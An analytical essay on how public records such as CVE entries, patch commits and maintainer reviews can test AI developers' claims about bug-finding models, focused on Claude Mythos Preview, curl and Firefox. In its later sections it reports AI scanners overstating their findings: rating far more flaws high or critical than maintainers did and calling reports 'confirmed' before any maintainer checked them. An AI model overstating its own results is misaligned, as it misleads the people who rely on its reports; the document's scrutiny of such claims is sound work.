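# Public Records as Independent Checks on AI Capability Claims

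## What would count as an independent check on an AI capability claim?

A capability claim is a public statement by an AI developer that its system can do, or has done, a specified thing. Developers often publish such claims before anyone outside the company can test the system. For some claims, though, there are relevant records that the developer does not fully control. A security flaw may get an entry in a public database and a fix in the affected program's source code. A mathematical result may come with a proof that a computer can check, contest organisers score entries, and outsiders may later run their own tests. A public artifact is a record or object of this sort that is open to outsiders and relevant to a claim. How much it can settle depends on which part of the claim it concerns and who controls it.

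On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that the model had already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave technical details of only a few, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". About a week later VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, searched the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives security flaws their public identifiers, and found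 only one record that it could tie to the project by name.

That was weak evidence against Anthropic because of lag, the time between a claim and the appearance of a record that can test it. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the details withheld from their post within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting each flaw to the software's maker. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that deadline was 20 August. For many others the 135 days had not begun, because human reviewers had to check each report before it was sent. Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic opened a public ledger of its disclosures on 22 May and did not update it until the project was almost five months old. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, found that the monthly number of high- and critical-severity CVE records had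 jumped well past its earlier peak. By then OpenAI had started a similar effort, so the jump could not be attributed to one model.

### Four claims in one announcement

An announcement like Anthropic's combines several claims: that the result is real, that it is new, that the named system produced it, and that it is typical of what the system does. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

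Confirming that a reported flaw exists is often the easiest part. Most of the flaws Anthropic described were memory errors, which a program called Address Sanitizer detects as the software runs. Carlini and colleagues reported that they had sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, and all proved genuine. Severity is harder to establish. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the new model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic's estimate of over a thousand critical flaws, and thousands more of high severity, assumes the same rate of agreement for reports that no contractor had reviewed. The company sends its most severe findings to human reviewers, so the 198 may not resemble the rest.

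A real result may not be new, which matters more than usual with AI systems because a model can reproduce something from its training data. Carlini and colleagues searched for unknown flaws partly for this reason, since a model cannot have memorized a flaw that nobody has ever described. But a new database entry does not prove that a flaw was unknown, because the flaw may already have been described in a forgotten bug report or an old mailing-list message.

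Attribution is the link between a result and the system, people and tools that produced it. In Anthropic's tests, the model worked inside a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, runs its attempts and filters its output. The harness set up an isolated copy of the program under test. The model ranked the source files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and separate runs then started on the most promising files. Another copy of the model then read each bug report and discarded the trivial ones. Anthropic's researchers state that this process found almost all of the flaws with no human help after the initial prompt.

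A CVE record, which identifies a publicly known software vulnerability, cannot confirm that an AI model found it. The organisation that issues the identifier, known as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), fills in the credits. It is often the maker of the affected software, and VulnCheck found no standard way of writing the credits. The Firefox entries from early 2026 credit seven people "using Claude from Anthropic" but do not give the model's version. An entry for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, credits two researchers from the security company Aisle and one from Anthropic, without showing who found what or with which tools.

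To judge whether a success is typical, a reader needs the denominator, which is the number of attempts, candidates or problems the developer's announced successes came from. Anthropic's best-known example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues themselves warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. Finding a flaw that serious cost nearer $20,000, though the same runs also produced several dozen lesser findings.

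A full count of attempts gives a success rate only for the tasks that the developer tried. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what a developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They judge that a high score supports the claim that a model can answer such questions, but does little to support the broader claim, made by some developers, that it is capable of general graduate-level reasoning. The same caution applies to finding software bugs. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify, and success there is weaker evidence that a model can find other kinds of flaw.

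### Claim, artifact and verdict

A passed check can mislead even on the narrow question of whether a result is real. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes every check as a chain from claim to artifact to verdict. The claim is what the author states, in words or formulas. The artifact is what a tool examines, such as a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation. The verdict is the tool's output, such as "proof accepted". A well-tested tool makes the step from artifact to verdict reliable, but not the earlier step, in which a person or, increasingly, an AI system translates the claim into a form the tool can run.

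A correct test result can fail to establish a capability claim. Suppose a developer announces that its model has written a program that finds the largest number in any list. The program starts with a "best so far" of 0, goes through the list, and updates that value whenever it finds a larger number. An automatic test runs it on the lists (3, 1, 2), (5, 9, 4) and (7, 7), and it passes all three by correctly returning 3, 9 and 7. But the claim is false, because given the list (−4, −2), the program returns 0, which is not in the list. The test established that the program works on three lists of positive numbers, whereas the announcement was about all lists.

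A second testing tool, given the same three lists, would agree with the first but add no new evidence. Repairing the program would not confirm the rest of the announcement either, because programmers have known how to solve this problem for decades, an engineer might have written the repair, and the developer might have picked the one working program out of fifty.

Eigner and colleagues point out that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. Their remedy is to settle the wording of the claim before any tool runs, and then to translate each artifact back, literally, into a plain sentence. In the miniature, that sentence would be "the program returns the largest number in these three lists", and its mismatch with the claim would be obvious. Where the wording is ambiguous, a person has to decide. They tried the tool-checking part of the method on the statement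 that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679. Two of their three tools refuted the statement read as an exact value and proved it read as a rounded one, and the third could decide neither. Only the person who made the statement knows which reading was meant.

Eigner and colleagues acknowledge weak points in their method. A single AI model writes the artifacts for all the tools, so it can make the same misreading three times. They also tried the method on only two short claims and have not measured how often it catches a mismatch.

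Public records cover specific results. A CVE record is a judgment that one particular flaw exists, and a contest score is a judgment of one set of answers. Claims about "thousands" of flaws or about mathematical ability in general need further evidence or reasoning.

### Who controls the record

Software engineers had to define independence well before AI developers did. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a 1993 study of Space Shuttle software, divides it into technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the system and preferably use their own tools, since shared tools can hide errors from both teams. Managerial independence means that the checkers decide what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation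 controls their budget. A checker can have one kind without another. For example, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but the programme provided part of its funding. The US Air Force told the study's committee that the further a checking team stood from the developers, the later its findings arrived.

Whether a public record counts as an independent check depends on who creates it, who can alter it, who pays for it, and who chooses what enters it. Anthropic's 198 reviewed reports are only moderately independent by these criteria. The reviewers were outside professionals, but Anthropic paid them, supplied the reports and published the tally. Anyone can read the company's disclosure ledger, but Anthropic writes it and decides when to update it.

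A checker paid by a developer can still be independent if the payment gives the developer no influence over the result. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses whether it took money. No payment depends on the findings. SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the write-up, and a company may have confidential business information removed from a report but not unfavourable results. The auditing organisation AVERI is stricter about cash. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. It does accept credits for using the models of several developers, including Google DeepMind, though these credits also have value and a developer can stop granting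 them.

These questions give a rough ranking of the five kinds of record. Tests that outsiders design, run and pay for rank highest. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* is an example. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests and found an improvement over earlier models, although it needed access to an unreleased system to do so. Official contest results come next, since the organisers set the problems and mark the answers, but the developer decides whether to enter. Patches are third. The software's maintainers accept each change into a public history, but the AI developer chooses which flaws to report to them. CVE records rank slightly lower, because the issuing organisation decides how to word the entry and the credits and can revise them later. Machine-checked proofs rank last because the developer has the most control over them,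 often choosing the problem and supplying both the formal statement and the proof. They are still the easiest for a stranger to recheck, and a low rank does not make a record weak evidence.

### How often a disclosure is checkable on its own

Outside records would matter less if developers published enough for readers to check their claims directly. Chaudhury's audit *From Claim to Check*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested whether they do. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public disclosures by 12 model developers and assessed whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. Scoring the claims on a six-field reproducibility rubric devised for the audit, Chaudhury found 21% of them, or about 13, directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol,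 and lack of access to the setting in which the developer had run the evaluation. Ambiguous wording was also the problem with the 0.37 figure, since nobody can build the right artifact for a claim that has two readings.

The audit is a proof of concept, and its 21% figure is imprecise. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of all such claims, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 33%, and claims from the same document probably share the same defects, which would widen it further. The audit covers about five claims per developer on average, too few to rank companies. The result also depends on how strict the rubric is. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a three-point scale to rate 412 safety, evaluation and alignment claims. They came from 68 model descriptions on the Hugging Face hosting site and 24 reports from the HELM benchmark project. It rated 38.1% of the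 claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, and safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported. The two studies examined different documents by different standards, so the gap between 21% and 38% does not show that either is wrong.

Neither percentage measures how many claims are true. A claim that fails Chaudhury's test may be accurate, and may still be checkable with evidence from elsewhere. A reader of Anthropic's April post could not check a reported flaw in an unnamed program until the program's maintainers had published a fix and Anthropic had identified the flaw.

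## What does a CVE record show about an AI system's bug-finding?

A CVE record is the usual public trace of a flaw that a software maker has dealt with. It is good evidence that the flaw is real, because someone responsible for the software has normally examined the report and agreed. It is weaker evidence that the flaw is serious, and it rarely shows how anyone found it.

### From private report to published record

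A minor flaw in OpenSSL went through every step in early 2026. On 6 January, Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout of Aisle privately told the OpenSSL project that some of its code could read up to 15 bytes past the end of its input. On certain processors, this would crash the program if the data was in an unlucky position in memory. OpenSSL is its own CNA, so it both received the report and decided whether the flaw qualified for an identifier. It reserved CVE-2026-28386 on 27 February and published an advisory and the CVE record on 7 April, 91 days after the report (OpenSSL, 2026).

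The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, leaves most of the judgment to the CNA. The current version of its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in effect since 25 August, requires a CNA to have "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, but not to reproduce the flaw or ask an outsider to confirm it. The CNA closest to the product, usually its maker, has the right to decide first. If the maker decides that a flaw exists, other CNAs should accept that. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should still issue an identifier.

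The maintainers' own examination is therefore often the only test of the flaw, and the rules do not set how thorough it must be. It is still a useful check on an AI developer because maintainers do not work for the developer and have little reason to confirm flaws that do not exist, since a new record means admitting that their own product was defective. Money does sometimes pass between the two sides, though. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) notes that Anthropic donated $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation to help open-source maintainers respond to AI bug-finding.

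The later steps add no test. To publish a record, the CNA must name an affected product, describe the flaw and its type, and link to at least one public reference. Credits are optional. OpenSSL's advisory states that Fort and Kohout reported the flaw and wrote the fix, and that Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it independently on 10 March. The catalogue entry, the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-28386* (2026), gives no reporting dates and lists all three people as both reporters and developers of the fix. A researcher who counted credits automatically would wrongly give Anthropic partial credit for a patch that, by OpenSSL's account, Aisle wrote. OpenSSL also entered "UNKNOWN" in the field for how the flaw was discovered.

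Severity ratings are also judgments. OpenSSL rated the flaw low on its own scale. Many other organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts eight judgments, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 count as high and those from 9.0 as critical. On 10 April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a score of 9.1 to the record, based on the assumption that an attacker could easily trigger the flaw over a network and would gain access to confidential data. But OpenSSL had written in the same record that the flaw discloses no information, because the extra bytes never reach the output. Changing the confidentiality input to "none" lowers the score to 7.5. A change log on the CVE tracker of Arawa (2026) shows a score of 4.7 from earlier the same day, based on a difficult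 attack by someone already on the machine. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-28386*, the Linux supplier's page on the flaw, rates the impact on Red Hat products as "Moderate". A scorer can reach any of these ratings by reading a description, without attempting an attack.

### Flaws without records, and records without agreement

Many real flaws never get a CVE record. The rules forbid a CNA from issuing identifiers for flaws that nobody intends to disclose, and advise against issuing them for software that was never publicly available. Flaws found in a company's internal code may therefore never appear in the catalogue. Some projects publish only a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), which may not have a matching CVE record. Maintainers may also fix a flaw without realising that it affects security, or decide that it does not.

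Software maintainers may be too busy to handle vulnerability reports, which can delay CVE records. In the posts around *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, describes how its maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to recover from the workload. Curl is a CVE Numbering Authority, which means it assigns CVE IDs for its own flaws. The CVE Program had told the maintainers that they must answer some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg expected that, at worst, someone else would assign an ID in an emergency, but nobody needed to. An AI developer that tried to report flaws to curl that month would have had no CVE records for them until later.

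If a software maker will not request an identifier for a flaw, the finder can ask MITRE, a non-profit that serves as a CNA of last resort and accepts such requests when the claim appears valid. This is why curl does not simply ignore trivial flaws. Stenberg writes that if curl withheld an identifier from a real vulnerability, someone else would issue it. He describes a growing class of AI-found flaws that depend on strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Each one that qualifies gets a record, which adds as much to a simple count as the record of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer.

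Some records describe flaws that may not exist. The CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* allows a CNA of last resort to publish a record with a "DISPUTED" tag when the evidence does not prove a vulnerability. According to MITRE, disputes arise more often after publication than before, so a count made on the day a record appears may include flaws that the product's maker later contests. CNAs can also withdraw records, merge several into one, or split one into several.

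### The April search for Anthropic's flaws

VulnCheck's April search ran into most of these problems. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and read the 75 that matched. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' integrations with them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or outside collaborators. They covered 28 flaws in Firefox, nine in the encryption library wolfSSL, and one each in the web server NGINX Plus, the operating system FreeBSD and OpenSSL.

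VulnCheck could explicitly tie only one flaw, CVE-2026-4747 in FreeBSD, to Project Glasswing, and it relied on Anthropic's own description of the flaw to do so. The flaw's credit line reads "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" and doesn't mention Mythos or Glasswing. Garrity (2026) found in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures later omitted the flaw.

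VulnCheck's conclusion that Glasswing's publicly attributable impact was "limited so far" was fair, but a count of one was only a weak lower bound on what Mythos had found. The search could find a flaw only if its maintainers had already published it, the CNA had filled in the optional credits, and the credits named Anthropic. If Mythos had found 3,000 flaws and more than 99% were still unfixed, fewer than 30 would have had a fix by then, and some of those would have lacked a record or a credit. A count of one is therefore equally unsurprising whether Anthropic's claim was true or greatly exaggerated.

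The larger count, 40, is not a lower bound on the number of flaws Mythos found either. Thirty of the 40 records appeared before the announcement, and the Firefox flaws among them may be the work of an earlier Claude model. Sorting the credits by hand also introduces errors. VulnCheck attributed ten of the flaws to a programme run by Calif.io, an outside security firm working with Anthropic, but its own table lists Carlini alone in the credit for one of the ten.

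By July the count was much higher. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) linked 126 published CVE records to Glasswing, which Anthropic then claimed had produced more than 23,000 findings. Some of the rise probably reflects better matching, since by then VulnCheck could compare records with Anthropic's ledger. But in April most of those 126 flaws had no public record tying them to the project, so April's low count had more to do with timing and poor labels than with a lack of real flaws.

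### One flaw, several finders

The OpenSSL flaw from January is among VulnCheck's 40. Gaynor reported it 63 days after Aisle did and 11 days after OpenSSL had reserved its CVE identifier. The episode still supports the modest claim that an Anthropic researcher independently found a real flaw before OpenSSL disclosed it. It does not show that Mythos found the flaw. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, suggests that Gaynor was "likely using Mythos", but OpenSSL's advisory does not confirm this.

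Fort thinks the episode supports his view that a purpose-built system matters more than the model inside it. He sells such a system, and he concedes that one shared discovery can't settle much. The dates also show when each company reported the bug, which may not reflect when it started looking. Aisle had been working on OpenSSL since mid-2025. If Anthropic began looking in March, its later report would not indicate which system was better.

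Aisle's own count has a similar problem. Fort writes that Aisle's system discovered five of the seven flaws in OpenSSL's April advisory. OpenSSL received six separate reports of one of them, CVE-2026-28389, between 13 February and 30 March, and Aisle's was the last. It received four reports of another, and Aisle's was the third. Fort does mention the other finders, but if every team counts CVE-2026-28389 as its own discovery, adding up the teams' totals will count it six times. A flaw that six teams report within seven weeks is also poor evidence of exceptional capability, since many people with different tools could evidently find it.

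Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws listed in Anthropic's ledger before the company reported them. The flaws were real, and Anthropic's models may have found them without help.

CVE records also don't show how the work was divided between people and software. The rules allow a credit to name a tool but don't require a description of what the tool did. Aisle's *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) states that people choose the targets and supervise the system but do not find the flaws themselves. Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ that attackers later exploited, described the work as 80% Claude and 20% "gift-wrapping by a human". Both descriptions come from the finders and cannot be checked against the catalogue.

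### What curl's maintainers found

Readers can follow the maintainers' examination more closely for curl, because Stenberg publishes the outcome. By his count, the program and its library have more than twenty billion installations. In spring 2026 the Linux Foundation offered him access to Mythos on Anthropic's behalf. He never received it, but someone who had access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him and sent him a report in early May.

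The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". curl's security team spent some hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The report used "confirmed" to mean that the AI system had rechecked its findings against the source code, with no maintainer involved. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

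Stenberg credited other AI tools with more. Over the previous eight to ten months, scans by Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVE records. He saw no sign that Mythos was much better and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that the comparison favours earlier tools, which had easier bugs to find, and that Mythos might do better on other programs.

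The scan clearly missed a good deal, even though curl is one of the most heavily tested C programs in existence and the Mythos report predicted that the core of the code would yield nothing. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of which Aisle had found. This is some evidence against the model, but weaker than it seems, because it compares one scan of unknown cost with the work of many teams. Aisle (2026) describes a "wave of research" on curl after Stenberg's post.

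Anthropic first found one trivial flaw in curl, but later found a more serious one. In October, curl fixed CVE-2026-92392, a memory error that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the error with OSS Scanner, a service the company runs for open-source projects. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely, but the project rated the flaw's severity high, a level it had used only twice since 2021.

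Curl then enrolled in the service, and on 5 November OSS Scanner sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by Stenberg, reports that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The patch suggested for the remaining one would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The results can't be attributed specifically to Mythos, because Stenberg believes that Anthropic has not said which model the service uses.

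OSS Scanner's success rate depends heavily on what it is claimed to find. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified genuine problems, but only five (11%) identified vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks the scanner labels far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. His project had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity flaw, so the same reports might have produced more CVE records a few months earlier. Readers can check his judgment because curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public since 26 October.

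The curl results don't show how often maintainers would confirm Anthropic's claims in general. One confirmed flaw out of five has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 62%, even if the five were a random sample of Mythos's findings, which they were not. Programs tested less thoroughly than curl probably contain more serious flaws, and other maintainers may draw the line between a bug and a vulnerability differently. The curl case is most useful as a reason for caution when a developer describes flaws as "confirmed" before maintainers have replied.

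### The jump in severe vulnerabilities

If AI systems have become much better at finding flaws, the effect should show up in the CVE catalogue as a whole, regardless of who is credited. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux, Mozilla and OpenSSL. It chose well-known organisations to keep out unreliable submissions. The June 2026 count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement.

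In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 records for June and about 2,500 for July. It also raised the previous monthly high from about 440 to about 490, because organisations add and revise severity scores after publication. This lowers June's count to about 3.2 times the previous high, and July's is about five times.

Epoch AI considers it almost certain that easier discovery explains part of the rise, but warns that more people may also have been looking. The number of flaws found depends on the quality and number of searches, and the catalogue does not record searches. CVE submissions were also rising before Mythos. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported that they grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

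The rise in CVE records supports the claim that AI tools in general have made flaws easier to find, but it does not point to one developer. Garrity found that records for Google's Chrome browser were up 563% by May from a year earlier, but Google had not confirmed which tools were responsible. GitHub's figures had risen by 476%, and its staff said no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume.

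A change at NIST complicates any count by severity. The agency runs the National Vulnerability Database, which copies the CVE catalogue and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST used to aim to add these details to every record. Since 15 April 2026, eight days after the Mythos announcement, it has given some records priority. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026) summarises the criteria as flaws that attackers are known to exploit, software the federal government uses, and software a presidential order defines as critical. NIST still lists the other records, but with no date for adding the details. It has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score where the CNA has already provided one.

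A count of severe flaws from NIST's database will therefore miss some that nobody has scored. More of the remaining scores will come from the software's maker alone. Comparing early and late 2026 in that database means comparing two scoring systems. Epoch AI takes its data from the CVE catalogue itself, so NIST's change is unlikely to explain the jump it found. But the catalogue has inconsistencies too. CISA scored January's OpenSSL flaw as critical and OpenSSL rated it low, so whether a tally counts it as severe depends on which score it uses.

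### How a count can mislead

The CVE rules make it difficult for a finder to inflate a total by reporting one flaw as several. Flaws get separate identifiers only if developers could fix them independently, and a CNA that is unsure should issue just one. For example, if a number grows too large for its storage and this causes a program to write past the end of a buffer, the two errors count as one vulnerability. The rules are looser across products, where a CNA that is unsure whether two programs share the faulty code should issue two identifiers. The software's maker usually decides how many to issue, which limits the finder's influence. But security researchers can also become CNAs, and may then assign identifiers to their own discoveries in software that no other CNA covers.

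No rule stops a developer from pointing its system at neglected programs and collecting CVE records quickly. A commenter on Aisle's OpenSSL announcement suspected that even OpenSSL, a famous library, is in poor condition. The commenter also passed on a remark that none of the 12 flaws in OpenSSL's January release affected BoringSSL, Google's version of the same code. That remark is second-hand and proves little, since Google may have removed the affected features. Every CVE record names the product, so readers can at least check whether a developer chose easy targets.

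Severity is easier to inflate. Among flaws in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had scored, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. By contrast, Anthropic had earlier found that its contractors matched the model's exact rating in 89% of cases. The two samples differ, and maintainers may have reasons to play down a flaw, such as avoiding an emergency release. But the maintainers, unlike the contractors, did not work for Anthropic, and a claim about "thousands" of severe flaws depends heavily on whose ratings are right.

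VulnCheck runs a service that accepts vulnerability reports, and Garrity recalls that the surge of AI-driven reports began as "slop" before its quality improved. Stenberg says that invented reports have practically disappeared from curl since spring 2026. He now receives a stream of long, mostly accurate reports about minor problems. These are harder to dismiss than invented ones, and a persistent submitter could use them to build up a high CVE count, because a CNA that is unsure whether to issue an identifier is supposed to issue one.

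### Other AI bug-finders

These weaknesses also limit comparisons between developers. Aisle's website lists 231 CVE records in 57 projects, and 94 of the records (41%) have high or critical severity. In VulnCheck's April list, 36 of the 40 records (90%) had scores in that range. But 28 of those 40 came from Firefox, and memory errors in a browser tend to score high because any website can send the browser data, so the difference does not show that Anthropic's systems find worse flaws. Neither list shows how many programs the developer searched without success.

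Google's bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, and OpenAI's Codex Security are harder to rank, because the recent counts that might include their work mix it with other tools' work. Garrity suspected that Mythos and Google's own models together caused the increase in Chrome's records, but could not separate their contributions. Stenberg's count of 200 to 300 fixes covers Codex Security, Aisle and ZeroPath together. A fair comparison would require each system to search the same code at the same time and with the same budget, before the others had removed the easy bugs.

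VulnCheck combined its list of flaws linked to Anthropic with a list from Berkeley researchers, which gave 1,061 CVE records for AI-assisted discoveries by July. It had evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Only one of the 14 was among the 126 records linked to Glasswing. Exploitation is a stricter test of a flaw's importance than a severity score because somebody has to make an attack work. But attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, and they may never use one that maintainers fix promptly.

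## What do patches and public code reveal that an announcement does not?

A patch commit is a recorded change to a program's source code that fixes a flaw. Where the code is public, the commit is usually better evidence of the flaw than a CVE record, because it contains the repair. Anyone can see which lines changed, when, under whose name and, in many projects, who reviewed the change. Firefox's developers also put the bug report's number in the commit message, so once the report is public, readers can look up the problem that prompted the change.

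One of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in spring 2026 involved tables on web pages. Firefox stored a number in a 16-bit field, which can hold values only up to 65,535, and a page could overflow the field by adding enough rows to a table. Without trusting Mozilla, a programmer can confirm that such an error existed by comparing the code before and after the fix. But the code does not show how the error was found. It could have been found by an engineer, a language model, or a fuzzer, which is a program that feeds software huge amounts of random or malformed input. The code also does not show whether an attacker could have used the error for anything worse than crashing a browser tab.

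The details attached to a commit are less reliable than the code. Git, the tool most projects use to track changes, takes the author's name and the date from the author's computer, so either can be wrong. Even an accurate date shows only when someone wrote the fix, which may be long after someone found the flaw. Browser makers also tend to word the messages on security fixes vaguely and keep the linked reports private for a time, so that attackers cannot learn from them before users have updated.

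### Counting the fixes in Firefox 150

Mozilla released Firefox 150 on 21 April 2026 and announced the same day, in *The zero-days are numbered*, that the release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. The official list of security fixes, published at the same time (Mozilla, 2026), credited Anthropic in only three CVE records.

In *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, a security blogger at flyingpenguin compared the two documents and concluded that the claim of 271 had collapsed. The blogger pointed out that the numbers had matched in February, when Mozilla announced 22 flaws found with an earlier Claude model and 22 of the 51 records for Firefox 148 named Anthropic. The blogger considered whether the missing flaws might be in three records that each covered a large group of memory errors, but rejected this because those records credited only Mozilla's engineers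 and its fuzzing team. The post suggested that Mozilla might instead have counted unsorted raw reports, harmless defects, or every occurrence of a single mistake. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* also noted the three credits and inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gave a different explanation in May, which was that the flaws were in the grouped records. In February, Anthropic's researchers had run the model and sent Mozilla the results, so Mozilla credited them as outside reporters. For Firefox 150, Mozilla's engineers ran the model themselves. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, whatever tool they used, and credits the staff. The three records that named Anthropic came from reports its researchers had sent a couple of months earlier. None of the three was among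 the 271, so the blogger had compared two separate sets of bugs.

According to Mozilla, the three grouped records covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is 45 more than 271 because Mozilla's security team also finds bugs with fuzzers, other AI models and inspection by hand. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, including 41 that outsiders reported. Besides the 271, Mozilla found 111 itself, which it divided roughly into thirds: bugs found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, bugs found with other models, and bugs found by other methods.

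| Number | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | CVE records for Firefox 150 that credit Anthropic | Public advisory |
| 316 | Bugs in the three grouped records for Firefox 150 | Public lists of bug numbers |
| 271 | Bugs found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 | Mozilla's statement |
| 423 | Security bugs fixed in all April releases | Mozilla's statement |

These figures are consistent with each other. A third of 111 is 37, so other models and methods should account for about 74 bugs in April, enough to include the 45 extra ones in Firefox 150. Consistency is a weak check, though, because Mozilla supplied nearly all the numbers.

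Outsiders can check the 316, because each grouped record links to a list of bug numbers. FreeBSD's *Mozilla -- Memory safety bugs* (2026), a notice to users of that operating system, reproduces the list for the first record, CVE-2026-6784. It has 55 numbers, but Mozilla's post gives 154. Tenable's *FreeBSD : Mozilla -- Memory safety bugs* has 154 numbers for the second record, but the post gives 55. Another Tenable page with the same title (2026) lists 107 for the third, which matches the post. Mozilla seems to have swapped the first two counts. The total is the same either way, but the second record covers bugs that were also present in a 2023 version of Firefox. If the lists are right, about 154 of the bugs dated from 2023 or earlier, rather than 55.

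The copied descriptions do not add independent evidence that the Firefox bugs are real. Tenable, a security company, took its description from FreeBSD's notice, and FreeBSD took it from the CVE record. Tenable also notes that its scanner checks only which version of Firefox a computer reports and does not test for the bugs.

### What "high" severity means without an exploit

Mozilla rated two thirds of the 271 bugs high (180), contrary to SecurityWeek's guess, and the rest moderate (80) or low (11). But a high rating means less than it might seem to, since Mozilla gives it to flaws that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger. Moderate flaws are similar but require unusual and complicated steps from the victim, and low ones are nuisances such as harmless crashes. Mozilla reserves "critical" for flaws of the same kind as "high" that are already public or that attackers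 are already using.

Mozilla generally assigns these ratings without building an exploit, or working attack. Its engineers instead look at how the browser fails. If Address Sanitizer reports that the program used memory after releasing it, or read or wrote outside the proper area, they assume that a determined attacker could exploit the flaw. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix, because it saves the time needed to build an exploit and avoids dismissing a dangerous bug, but it is a generous measure of what the model achieved. A high rating does not show that anyone could have used the flaw to take over a computer, and Mozilla explains that a single such bug is usually not enough. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker normally has to combine several flaws.

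Mozilla called all 271 findings "vulnerabilities" in its April post but mostly called them "bugs" in its May post. "Bugs" is the better word for the 11 rated low.

### Twelve reports released early

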